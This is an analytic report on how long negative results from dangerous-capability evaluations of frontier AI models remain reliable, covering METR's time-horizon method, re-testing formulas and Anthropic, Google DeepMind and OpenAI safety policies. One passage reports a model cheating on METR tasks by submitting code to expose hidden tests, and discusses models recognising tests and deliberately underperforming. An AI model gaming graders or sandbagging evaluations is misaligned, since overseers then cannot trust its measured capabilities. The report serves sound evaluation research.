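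A company may also revise the threshold itself. If it lowers the threshold, it can compare the old scores with the new limit without rerunning the evaluation, provided that the evaluators kept the scores and the tasks were close to the right difficulty. If it raises the threshold, a model that was above the old limit may now count as safe, although nobody has learned anything new about it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments in their policies without a clear justification. They say outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company publishes a record of its changes and the reasons for them.

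Some thresholds move even if their wording stays the same. Gekker and colleagues mention that a developer can set a threshold relative to what attackers can already do. As freely available tools improve, a given model offers attackers less extra help, so a finding that the model had crossed the threshold may stop being true, even though the world has become more dangerous. A developer that relies on this kind of threshold needs to know what other tools attackers have now, which its old test cannot show.

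Those other tools can also supply a step that the model was missing. Suppose an attack has five steps and a model can do all of them except the fourth. Evaluators who count only completed attacks will score it zero. If another company then releases a model that can do the fourth step, an attacker with access to both may be able to finish the attack. AISI avoids part of this problem on The Last Ones by counting how many of the 32 steps a model completes. Evaluators who also record which steps stopped the model can work out which later releases would fill the gap.

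New weaknesses in safeguards affect old results less directly. If evaluators tested a version of the model that never refuses, a newly discovered way around the refusals doesn't change their score. It may still affect the deployment decision, because the evaluators' advantage over attackers comes partly from having an unguarded version, and each weakness in the safeguards reduces that advantage. The old result is least reliable if evaluators tested only the guarded version, because some of the model's failures may have been refusals that attackers can now avoid.

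### Faults in the test

METR's time horizon is a good example of how a score can change after publication, because METR has examined its own method so closely. It gives each model about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, and fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The chance of success falls to 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer.

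Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalized large values of β, which made every curve too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, and a flatter curve through those successes falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. Weak models' horizons tended to be too short. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

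A 20% cut is small compared with METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. In a note METR had already published (METR, 2026), one of the main researchers on its time-horizon work said that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. If a 20% correction would change a release decision, that decision relied on more precision than the test had.

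Other choices in the method matter more. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks no longer skewed the fitted curve. The human times are also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. Noise in these times probably makes the longest tasks look longer than they are. One rough correction would reduce the horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

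Gekker and colleagues give the example of a test in which a model must find a flaw in a piece of code. If the flaw was in the model's training data, the model may solve the task from memory, and the test no longer measures whether it can find new flaws.

Frozen weights cannot contain answers published after training, but a model that can search the web may score higher on a repeat of the test because somebody has since published the solution. The higher score reflects a real advantage for an attacker who wants to exploit the flaw used in the test, but it does not show whether the model can find new flaws. Cutting off the internet would solve this problem but make the test less realistic, since attackers have the internet.

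About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10% for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it reduces the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are genuine, because the model is generally good at this type of problem, and attributes the drop to the small number of tasks. That seems likelier than training on the public tasks, but it is not much more reassuring, because it means a handful of tasks can move the result by 40%.

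A developer might even inflate a score without meaning to. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that in 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, all on publicly known topics. A company that happened to train its model on those topics could have raised the model's horizon without making it much better at anything else.

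A test becomes saturated when models solve nearly all of it. It can still show that a model is very capable, but it can no longer establish an upper limit on the model's ability. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved almost all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrower cyber suite, even with only 2.5 million tokens each, so AISI could not tell how quickly they would start to fail on longer tasks.

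METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as already nearly saturated. Results for weaker models remain useful because those models still fail many of the tasks.

A grader makes a model look weaker than it is if it rejects correct answers, and stronger if the model can trick it. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Some of the model's submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use to judge it.

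METR's three estimates for this model come from a single set of attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The scoring rule therefore changes the estimate more than twentyfold. The lowest estimate may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The highest is probably too high for software engineering. But when evaluators are testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, finding hidden source code is some evidence of that skill, and scoring it as failure could make them miss it. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so repeating the test with different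 instructions could give different results.

**Models that recognise a test.** If evaluators find that a model they tested last year can recognise tests and deliberately does worse on them, its failures on last year's tests lose most of their value as evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show considerable awareness of its own situation. Awareness doesn't prove that a model is holding back, and METR was relatively reassured because the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see. METR would worry more about a later model that behaved much better, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

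The direction of the error determines what a developer should do about an old negative result.

| Fault discovered later | Old score was probably | Effect on an old negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget or time limit too small | Too low | Weakens it |
| Grader rejected correct answers | Too low | Weakens it |
| Model recognised the test and held back | Too low | Weakens it |
| Test saturated | Stuck near the maximum | Test cannot rule out greater ability |
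| Answers in the training data | Too high | Leaves it standing |
| Undetected cheating | Too high | Usually leaves it standing |
| METR's fitting mistake, for strong models | Too high | Leaves it standing |

If a model stayed below a threshold even with an inflated score, its real ability was lower still, so correcting the score does not weaken that finding. A correction can, however, weaken a finding that depends on a comparison. A developer might argue that a new model is safe because it scored no higher than an older one. If the older model's score turns out to be inflated, the new model may be the more capable of the two, which would undermine the argument.

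### Whether thorough testing already covers later gains

A developer might reply that the first evaluation should therefore be thorough. If skilled evaluators have a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, fine-tune it, give it good tools and an enormous budget, and still cannot get it to do anything dangerous, then ordinary users are unlikely to do better next year. METR used similar reasoning when it framed its GPT-5 evaluation to cover further incremental development as well as the model itself.

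If evaluators keep raising the token budget until a model stops improving, they have good evidence that more tokens alone will not change the result later. Models did stop improving in some of the measurements. All six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on HealthBench did so within the usual budget, and on FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off earlier than their successors. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low score, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. AISI is trying to turn this approach into a standard by working out the smallest budget beyond which extra tokens do not help a model solve harder tasks.

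By contrast, all ten models that took AISI's narrower cyber suite were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of the five that attempted The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million. These budgets were already very large by the field's usual standards. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so evaluators who keep the same budget from year to year will miss more of the models' capability with each generation.

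A score that has levelled off can also rise again when the method changes. On HealthBench, longer runs added almost nothing, but letting the models submit several answers raised the share of good answers by 14.2 points. This figure counts the best answer from each run, so a user who could not recognise the best answer would gain less. Even so, the evaluators would have been wrong to conclude from the longer runs alone that the models had reached their limit.

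Evaluators also cannot use techniques that do not exist yet. In 2021, a thorough test of mathematical ability would have used a verifier that learned from final answers. Two years later, researchers had a better verifier, which Davidson and colleagues estimated improved performance as much as an eightfold increase in training computation would. Gains of that size may be rarer now that developers put so much work into elicitation, but nobody can rule them out.

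Thorough testing is therefore most convincing when the threat is an amateur, the model has stopped improving under several methods, and the task gives little feedback. It is least convincing for cyberattacks by skilled groups. Davidson and colleagues recommend that evaluators use the best enhancements available, still treat the result as a lower bound, and add a safety buffer. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded at least 10% of the time and met the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

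A buffer like this can still be inadequate if the test's token budget is too small. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. With 2 million tokens, it would fail even Anthropic's lenient standard. If each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by the same amount, as AISI found on average, the model gains a little over 5 percentage points each time and would have passed with 4 million tokens.

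## Estimating how long a negative result can be relied on

How long a negative result can be relied on depends on how far the model was below the capability threshold, how fast ability grows, and how quickly the developer can test again and respond. A simple formula combines these quantities, though it is only an illustration and doesn't come from any company's policy.

Suppose ability doubles every d months. If evaluators measure it at H today, it will be H × 2^(t/d) after t months, so it reaches the threshold H\* when t = d × log2(H\*/H). The logarithm is the number of doublings between H and H\*. The developer also needs some time, L, to run another evaluation and act on it, and has to start that long before ability reaches the threshold:

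T = d × log2(H\*/H) − L

T runs from the date of the test. If the company takes three weeks to approve a release, three weeks of T have passed by launch day.

Task length is a convenient measure because METR has tracked it across many models. A model with a 50% time horizon of 2 hours is three doublings short of a hypothetical 16-hour threshold (2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16). In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023, and about seven months since 2019. The table uses these three doubling times, with 131 days rounded to four months, and sets L at two months.

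| Doubling time | Time to threshold, before subtracting L | T if H is 2 hours | T if H is really 4 hours | T if H is really 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 267 days | 206 days | 117 days | 295 days |
| 4 months | 12 months | 10 months | 6 months | 14 months |
| 7 months | 21 months | 19 months | 12 months | 26 months |

The choice of trend makes the biggest difference. The two-month delay takes up nearly a quarter of the available time at the fastest rate and less than a tenth at the slowest. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a single evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Most of a two-month L would therefore be spent checking the result, deciding what to do and strengthening the safeguards.

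If a model's measured horizon is 2 hours but its true horizon is 4, the developer has one doubling time less than expected, however far away the threshold is. The confidence intervals in METR (2026) show that errors of this size are common. They matter most near the threshold. If the threshold is 16 hours, a model measured at 8 has one doubling left, and the same error would mean that it had already reached the threshold.

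### Errors in the inputs

The doubling time since 2024, 89 days, is probably the most relevant, but METR based it on fewer models and gave no confidence interval. For the period since 2023, the interval is 107 to 161 days, so three doublings could take from 321 to 483 days. METR's older task suite gave 109 days instead of 89. METR also calculated these rates before it corrected the fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, so the true doubling time since 2024 is probably somewhat longer than 89 days. As a rough check, METR reported in a January 2026 note that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or one doubling every three and a half months.

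H is less certain than d. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or almost five months if ability doubles every four months. The error would cancel out if the developer defined the threshold by an older model's score on the same tasks, because it would move both numbers together, but not if the threshold meant 16 hours of an actual attacker's work.

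A developer can allow for uncertainty in the estimate by using the upper end of the confidence interval in the formula. METR's estimate for GPT-5 on the newer task suite was 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. At the 89-day rate, and with two months for L, the central estimate gives a T of about 132 days for the 16-hour threshold. The upper end, 480 minutes (8 hours), gives 28 days.

Measurements also become less reliable as models approach this threshold. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and lower estimates can also be imprecise. Its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), so a developer with a 16-hour limit could not have ruled out that the model exceeded it. METR's November 2026 update also describes these capabilities as "getting harder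 to measure" in its title (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

The growth rate can change as well. METR examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and concluded that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If growth in task length sped up by the same factor, a margin that used to last 12 months would last a little over six (between four and eight, given the interval). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that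 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

Performance on other tasks may improve much more slowly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on how its staff use its models. In that data, the length of real research tasks that the models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Naam takes this as a reason to distrust the extrapolations in general. For a dangerous capability, it's a reason to estimate d from tasks that resemble that capability. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. The same is true of many cyber tasks, but of much less of the work involved in a biological attack. If there are no measurements on similar tasks, it is safer to assume the faster rate.

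### Successive models and a single released model

All these rates compare one model with the next. A developer can use them to estimate when its next model might cross a threshold, but not to decide how long it can keep the current model deployed. Time horizons double every four months across newer models, but that doesn't lengthen the time horizon of a model whose weights are frozen. For that model, d has to be the rate at which people get better at eliciting its capabilities.

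Researchers know far less about this rate, though they have recorded some very large individual gains. Barnett and Thiergart cite a cyber benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several tries. A single gain like this isn't enough to estimate a rate, because it doesn't show how long the next one will take.

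To measure the rate, evaluators would have to test one frozen model on the same tasks every few months, using the best tools available each time. METR did something loosely similar when it ran five models on the same tasks in its old and new evaluation software. With the new software, the estimated time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 for OpenAI's o3 and rose from 122 to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR was not trying to improve elicitation, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily, so the comparison mainly shows how easily noise could hide a modest gain.

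As a hypothetical example, suppose successive models double their task length every four months, while better elicitation doubles a frozen model's task length every 12. If both are three doublings below the threshold, the developer's newest model will reach it after 12 months and the frozen one after 36. A developer that applied the four-month rate to the frozen model would stop relying on a valid negative result two years too early, and might withdraw a model that was still below the threshold. The opposite mistake is the dangerous one, because a developer that applied the 12-month rate to successive models would expect them to stay below the threshold for three years when they would reach it in one.

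Adding the two rates together is also wrong, because it counts some of the progress in elicitation twice. METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each new model, so its trend already includes part of that progress.

Steady doubling may also be the wrong pattern for a frozen model. Gains might come quickly in the first months, while users are learning what the model can do, and then slow. Or there might be no gains for a year, until somebody builds another tool like Naptime. T is therefore a much rougher guide for a released model than for a series of new models.

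### The same estimate in effective compute

Some developers have measured progress in effective compute, and the arithmetic is similar. If training computation grows by a factor of c each year, and better algorithms make it a times as productive, effective compute grows by c × a. A rise by a factor of k then takes

12 × ln k / ln(c × a) months

If training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A fourfold rise, which Anthropic has used as a trigger for re-testing, then takes about 6.1 months. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead, the same rise takes about 4.9 months.

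These growth rates are assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation. The rate for algorithms is harder to establish, because a developer can count the computation it uses but has to estimate how much an older method would have needed for the same result. The answer is not very sensitive to such errors. A fourfold rise would take 8 months if total growth were eightfold a year, and 4.5 months if it were 40-fold.

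Growth in training compute doesn't affect a released model, because its training is over. Most algorithmic improvements don't help it either, unless people can apply them without retraining it. The useful measure is the compute-equivalent gain from post-training enhancements. Most of the gains Davidson and colleagues estimated were larger than fourfold, so a single enhancement could exceed the whole fourfold step, possibly within a week of the test.

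A fourfold rise in effective compute also corresponds to a large increase in task length. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, task length doubles 1.5 times during a fourfold rise at the four-month rate, or 2.1 times at the 89-day rate. The model in the first example had three doublings to spare. At the faster rate, a developer that waited for a fourfold rise before testing again would have 80 days of that margin left, and L would take up 61 of them.

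### Safety buffers and alert thresholds

A developer can also first decide how often to test, then calculate how large a safety buffer it needs for a negative result to remain reliable until the next test.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) marks the near edge of the buffer with an alert threshold. Google designs these thresholds to flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. They can draw on expert judgement as well as test scores. In the illustration, if a developer tests every I months, the alert threshold is

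A = H\* / 2^((I + L)/d)

If the developer tests every six months, L is two months and the doubling time is four months, a model's task length can double twice before the developer has tested it again and acted. The alert threshold for a 16-hour limit is therefore 4 hours. It would be 7.2 hours with a doubling time of seven months, and 2.4 hours with a doubling time of 89 days.

Google's framework allows but does not require Google to test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate. In the example, a developer whose doubling time fell from four months to 89 days could lower its alert threshold from 4 hours to 2.4, or keep it at 4 hours and test every 3.8 months.

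When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. If the model still seems far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response can include moving the alert threshold. That makes sense if the original buffer between the two was too cautious. But a company under pressure to release could use up the buffer through repeated adjustments, so each one needs new evidence of how far the model is from the critical level.

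Developers may not be able to measure how far a model is from a dangerous capability. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. In an October 2024 entry on the policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer. It wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but that it might need quantitative predictions later.

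In the same entry, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation. A rushed test that misses one doubling of ability loses a full doubling time, three or four months at recent rates, which offsets the three months gained by testing sooner. But a longer interval needs a larger buffer. If effective compute grew 30-fold a year, it would rise about 5.5-fold in six months, so a sixfold buffer would barely last from one test to the next.

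Some thresholds have no number that could go into a formula, so a developer can set a re-testing date only by judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

### Evidence that takes months to collect

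The most realistic tests of biological risk, in which people do the laboratory work, are also the slowest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks, from June to August 2025, on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other half could use only the internet.

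The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

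The trial's result was weak evidence of safety even in August 2025. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants may also have got less help from the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture of their work.

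The trial's results were already dated when they were published. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. If a developer had taken that long to re-test the model in the first example, only about 30 of the 267 days in L would have been left. This comparison is rough, because METR's rate is for software tasks, and models' ability to help with laboratory work may improve more slowly.

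The trial can't support a claim that a current model gives novices no significant help. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate, and note that newer, specialised biology models make fewer errors in some of the work that participants found hardest. Even for 2025 models, the trial supports only a general claim, because participants could switch freely between models and the results don't isolate the effect of any one.

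Other findings last longer. The success rate of the group without AI doesn't depend on any model, so researchers can use it to plan a trial large enough to detect an effect. The trial is also good evidence that high scores on biology benchmarks can overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The gap between benchmark scores and practical help may narrow as models and users improve, but a developer that argues from benchmark scores alone now has to address it.

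To judge whether the trial's result still applies to a new model, a developer could give quick tests of laboratory troubleshooting to both that model and the 2025 models. If the new model scored no higher, the old result would still be reasonable evidence about it. A higher score would not settle whether the result still applied, because the trial suggests that a better score may not mean more practical help.

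### Sudden jumps

The formula assumes that ability grows smoothly, but Barnett and Thiergart describe several ways this assumption can fail. The gap between a warning sign and the dangerous capability may be smaller than expected, so a model crosses it between two tests. The warning sign and the capability may appear together, for instance because the same change in training produced both. A new elicitation method can also improve both at once, so even a frozen model's abilities can jump.

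It's often hard to tell whether a jump has happened. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. With a four-month doubling time, the expected increase over two months would have been about 40%. But Lee points out that the uncertainty is so large that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact.

A developer can hold back some doublings, J, in case of a jump:

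T = d × (log2(H\*/H) − J) − L

In the first example, setting aside one doubling at the 89-day rate shortens T from 206 days to 117. If the developer also allows for an error of one doubling in H, 28 days remain. A single jump of three doublings would take the model from 2 hours to 16, and no re-testing interval would be short enough to give warning.

For misuse, a developer can still catch such a jump by testing a new model thoroughly before release, and can then add safeguards or decide not to release it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works less well when the danger is the model acting on its own. The harm could begin during training or internal use, before anyone has run the test.

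## Re-testing rules in AI companies' safety policies

Many companies set rules in their safety policies for when to test again after a negative result. Some rules depend on elapsed time, some on growth in training computation or measured capability, and some on a judgement that the earlier justification no longer holds. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all stopped using fixed numbers to decide when to test and relied more on judgement.

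### What each trigger catches

A time limit prompts a re-test even if nobody at the company has noticed a problem. Suppose a model has been on sale for five months with unchanged weights when an outside programmer publishes a much better scaffold for it. Under a six-month rule, the company tests the model again a month later, and if its evaluators try the new scaffold, they will find out what it adds. Cheaper tokens and new tools from other companies can also increase what the model can do without the company noticing. But any interval is arbitrary, and a company can meet the deadline with a poor test. It may also spend weeks re-testing a model that nobody has improved, or discover in month six a problem that began in month one.

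Growth in effective compute is a better guide to when new models need testing. If a rule requires re-testing after a fourfold increase, a company training a model with ten times the effective compute of the last one it tested has to test a checkpoint partway through training. The rule never applies to a released model, however much a better scaffold improves it. A company can instead use measured capability as the trigger. Capability is closer to what matters, but the company then has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. The company can start with a quick screening test, but the rule will then miss any capability gains that the screening test misses.

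People using judgement can consider things that numerical thresholds leave out, such as a security breach, a new jailbreak or a flaw in the grader, and can act before they have any test results. But a rule that depends on judgement doesn't require anyone to look for such problems, and the people who decide usually work for a company that would lose money by withdrawing the model. Outsiders can rarely tell when a company should have had doubts but didn't, whereas they can see when it has missed a six-month deadline.

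When a company's policy requires re-testing after either a set time or a set increase in effective compute, the time limit is usually reached first. Even if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a sixfold increase takes about eight months. At a steady rate, it would have to grow almost 1,300-fold a year to increase sixfold within three months. A growth limit alongside a three-month deadline therefore matters mainly when a company takes one large step, such as training a much bigger model.

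### Anthropic's rule from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute. It also committed to testing them every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and admitted that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It said the delay had let its teams refine their elicitation and produce better evaluations. The overrun hardly mattered, because even at the fastest rate METR has measured, the length of tasks that new models can complete grows by only about 2% in three days.

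The same review disclosed that some of the evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. This gap probably mattered more, and a company could have it even if it met every testing deadline. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. But by Davidson and colleagues' estimate, step-by-step prompting alone can improve a model as much as an increase in computation over twice the size of the one that would have required a new evaluation.

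Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval. Its new rule called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month cycle had made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. The revision also clarified how Anthropic defined the interval. Even a fixed deadline needs such details, for example whether evaluators must start or finish a test by then.

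Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the six-month rule. Anthropic measured the six months in calendar time, even when improvement was unusually fast, because it had no good way to measure how much the enhancements had added.

In 2024 Anthropic also stopped specifying its evaluations in advance. Instead, it would make an affirmative case that each model was far enough below the capability thresholds, using the best tests available at the time. It said that a predefined test might miss a new risk, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Choosing tests this way makes a company less likely to keep using an obsolete one, but it also makes results from different years harder to compare, since scores may differ only because the tests changed.

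Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect in February, introduced Risk Reports, which set out the dangers Anthropic sees in its models, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July.

Under version 3.4 of its safety policy, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. Each report covers the company's models and actions as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The report may mention later developments, but Anthropic doesn't promise to include them all. Anthropic introduced the coverage date so that it could be thorough without having to add very recent changes at short notice. It gave much the same reason when it relaxed its testing schedule in 2024.

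Anthropic must produce an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model used only by its staff could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed, in which case it must publish the analysis within 30 days.

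Anthropic compares each model with those it has already analysed, rather than with its immediate predecessor, so a series of small unexamined changes will eventually count as a significant one. The 30-day limit for internal models is weaker than it looks, because the 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it after staff start to use the model.

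### Fresh reports and old tests

A Risk Report must include capability evaluation results for every model it covers, but the policy sets no limit on how old those evaluations can be. The coverage date determines which models and safeguards the report describes, not how recently the models must have been tested.

Suppose Anthropic tests a model in January 2027 and releases it in February. It could cite the January results in reports published that April and October. The October report could remain the latest until April 2028, when the tests would be 15 months old, and Anthropic would still have kept to its schedule. The 2024 rule would have called for a comprehensive assessment by about July 2027, after six months of accumulated enhancements.

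The policy includes a general expectation that Anthropic will put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and it lists capability evaluations as one way to do so. A company that took this seriously would repeat a test once it had reason to distrust the old one. But the decision to repeat a test depends on the company's judgement, and the firm deadline applies only to the report.

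This has probably made little practical difference so far, because Anthropic releases new models so often. If the strongest model stays below a threshold when tested with current methods, the weaker models probably would too, although a weaker model could still be better at a particular skill.

Once the strongest model crosses the threshold, its results no longer provide indirect evidence that weaker models are below it. If Anthropic sells a weaker model without the safeguards for that threshold, the decision to do so then has to rest on that model's own negative result, and Anthropic has no fixed deadline for repeating the test.

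### How the August 2026 Risk Report aged

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered an unreleased system called Model 2 as well as models it had already released. METR's outside assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July and came out on 5 November. That gap of 113 days was much longer than the 30-day allowance between coverage date and publication. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

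Anthropic had trained stronger models by then. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's wider 11-week investigation. Two more unreleased models had finished training since the July date, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, so they are weak evidence of actual output, but a reported doubling is a good reason to ask whether the July assessment applies to the newer models.

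On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its policy that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its observations of current models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go.

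The six-month limit, counted from the August report, would have run to February 2027, so it alone would have let the July assessment stand for another three months. Relying on judgement was quicker, and allowed the use of a forecast that no test of an existing model could have supplied. But the determination appeared in an amendment to a prospectus, and a company about to sell shares has its own reasons to tell investors promptly. The determination is therefore weaker evidence of how fast Anthropic would act on a judgement that only its safety staff knew about.

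The August report also corrected an earlier one, downgrading Anthropic's February verdict. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that filters meant to catch help with biological weapons had not been running on contractors' traffic for 11 months. The fault lay in the safeguards, so neither tracking growth in effective compute nor repeating the capability tests would have revealed it. A scheduled report at least gives a company a regular occasion to check whether the safeguards it described last time are switched on.

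### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind began with a rule much like Anthropic's. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, it aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Version 3.1 replaces the fixed intervals with "material capability change assessments", alongside the alert thresholds.

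This avoids testing a model simply because a quarter has ended, but it requires someone at Google DeepMind to decide which changes are material. For a new or updated model, the staff who made the changes can compare it with the old one. If the weights stay the same but outsiders find a better way to use the model, no new version prompts a comparison, so the company has to be watching for such discoveries already.

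OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for new evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Its limit on compute growth was tighter than Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's, but it set no fixed interval between evaluations. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the compute multiple. It calls for a new assessment if OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys an existing model, such as by allowing customers to fine-tune it, and the existing reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards are no longer "reasonably applicable".

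The newer wording covers cases that a compute multiple misses, such as the release of a model's weights, which adds no training computation but undermines most of the assumptions behind a negative result. But the trigger still depends on an action by OpenAI. If the company changes nothing for a year while attackers learn to get more out of the model, the wording sets no date by which anyone must check whether the reports still apply.

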